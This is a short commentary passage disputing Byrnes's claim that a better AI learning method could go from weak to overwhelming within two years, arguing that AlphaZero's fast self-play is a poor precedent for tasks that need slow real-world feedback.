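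Byrnes is right that better learning methods must exist, because brains can learn from far less text than today's models use. But this doesn't show that developers who found such a method would get from a weak version to an overwhelming one within two years. His main precedent for that speed is AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that taught itself several board games. AlphaZero could practise as fast as its computers would run, while a program learning to build a company would have to wait to see whether customers came back.
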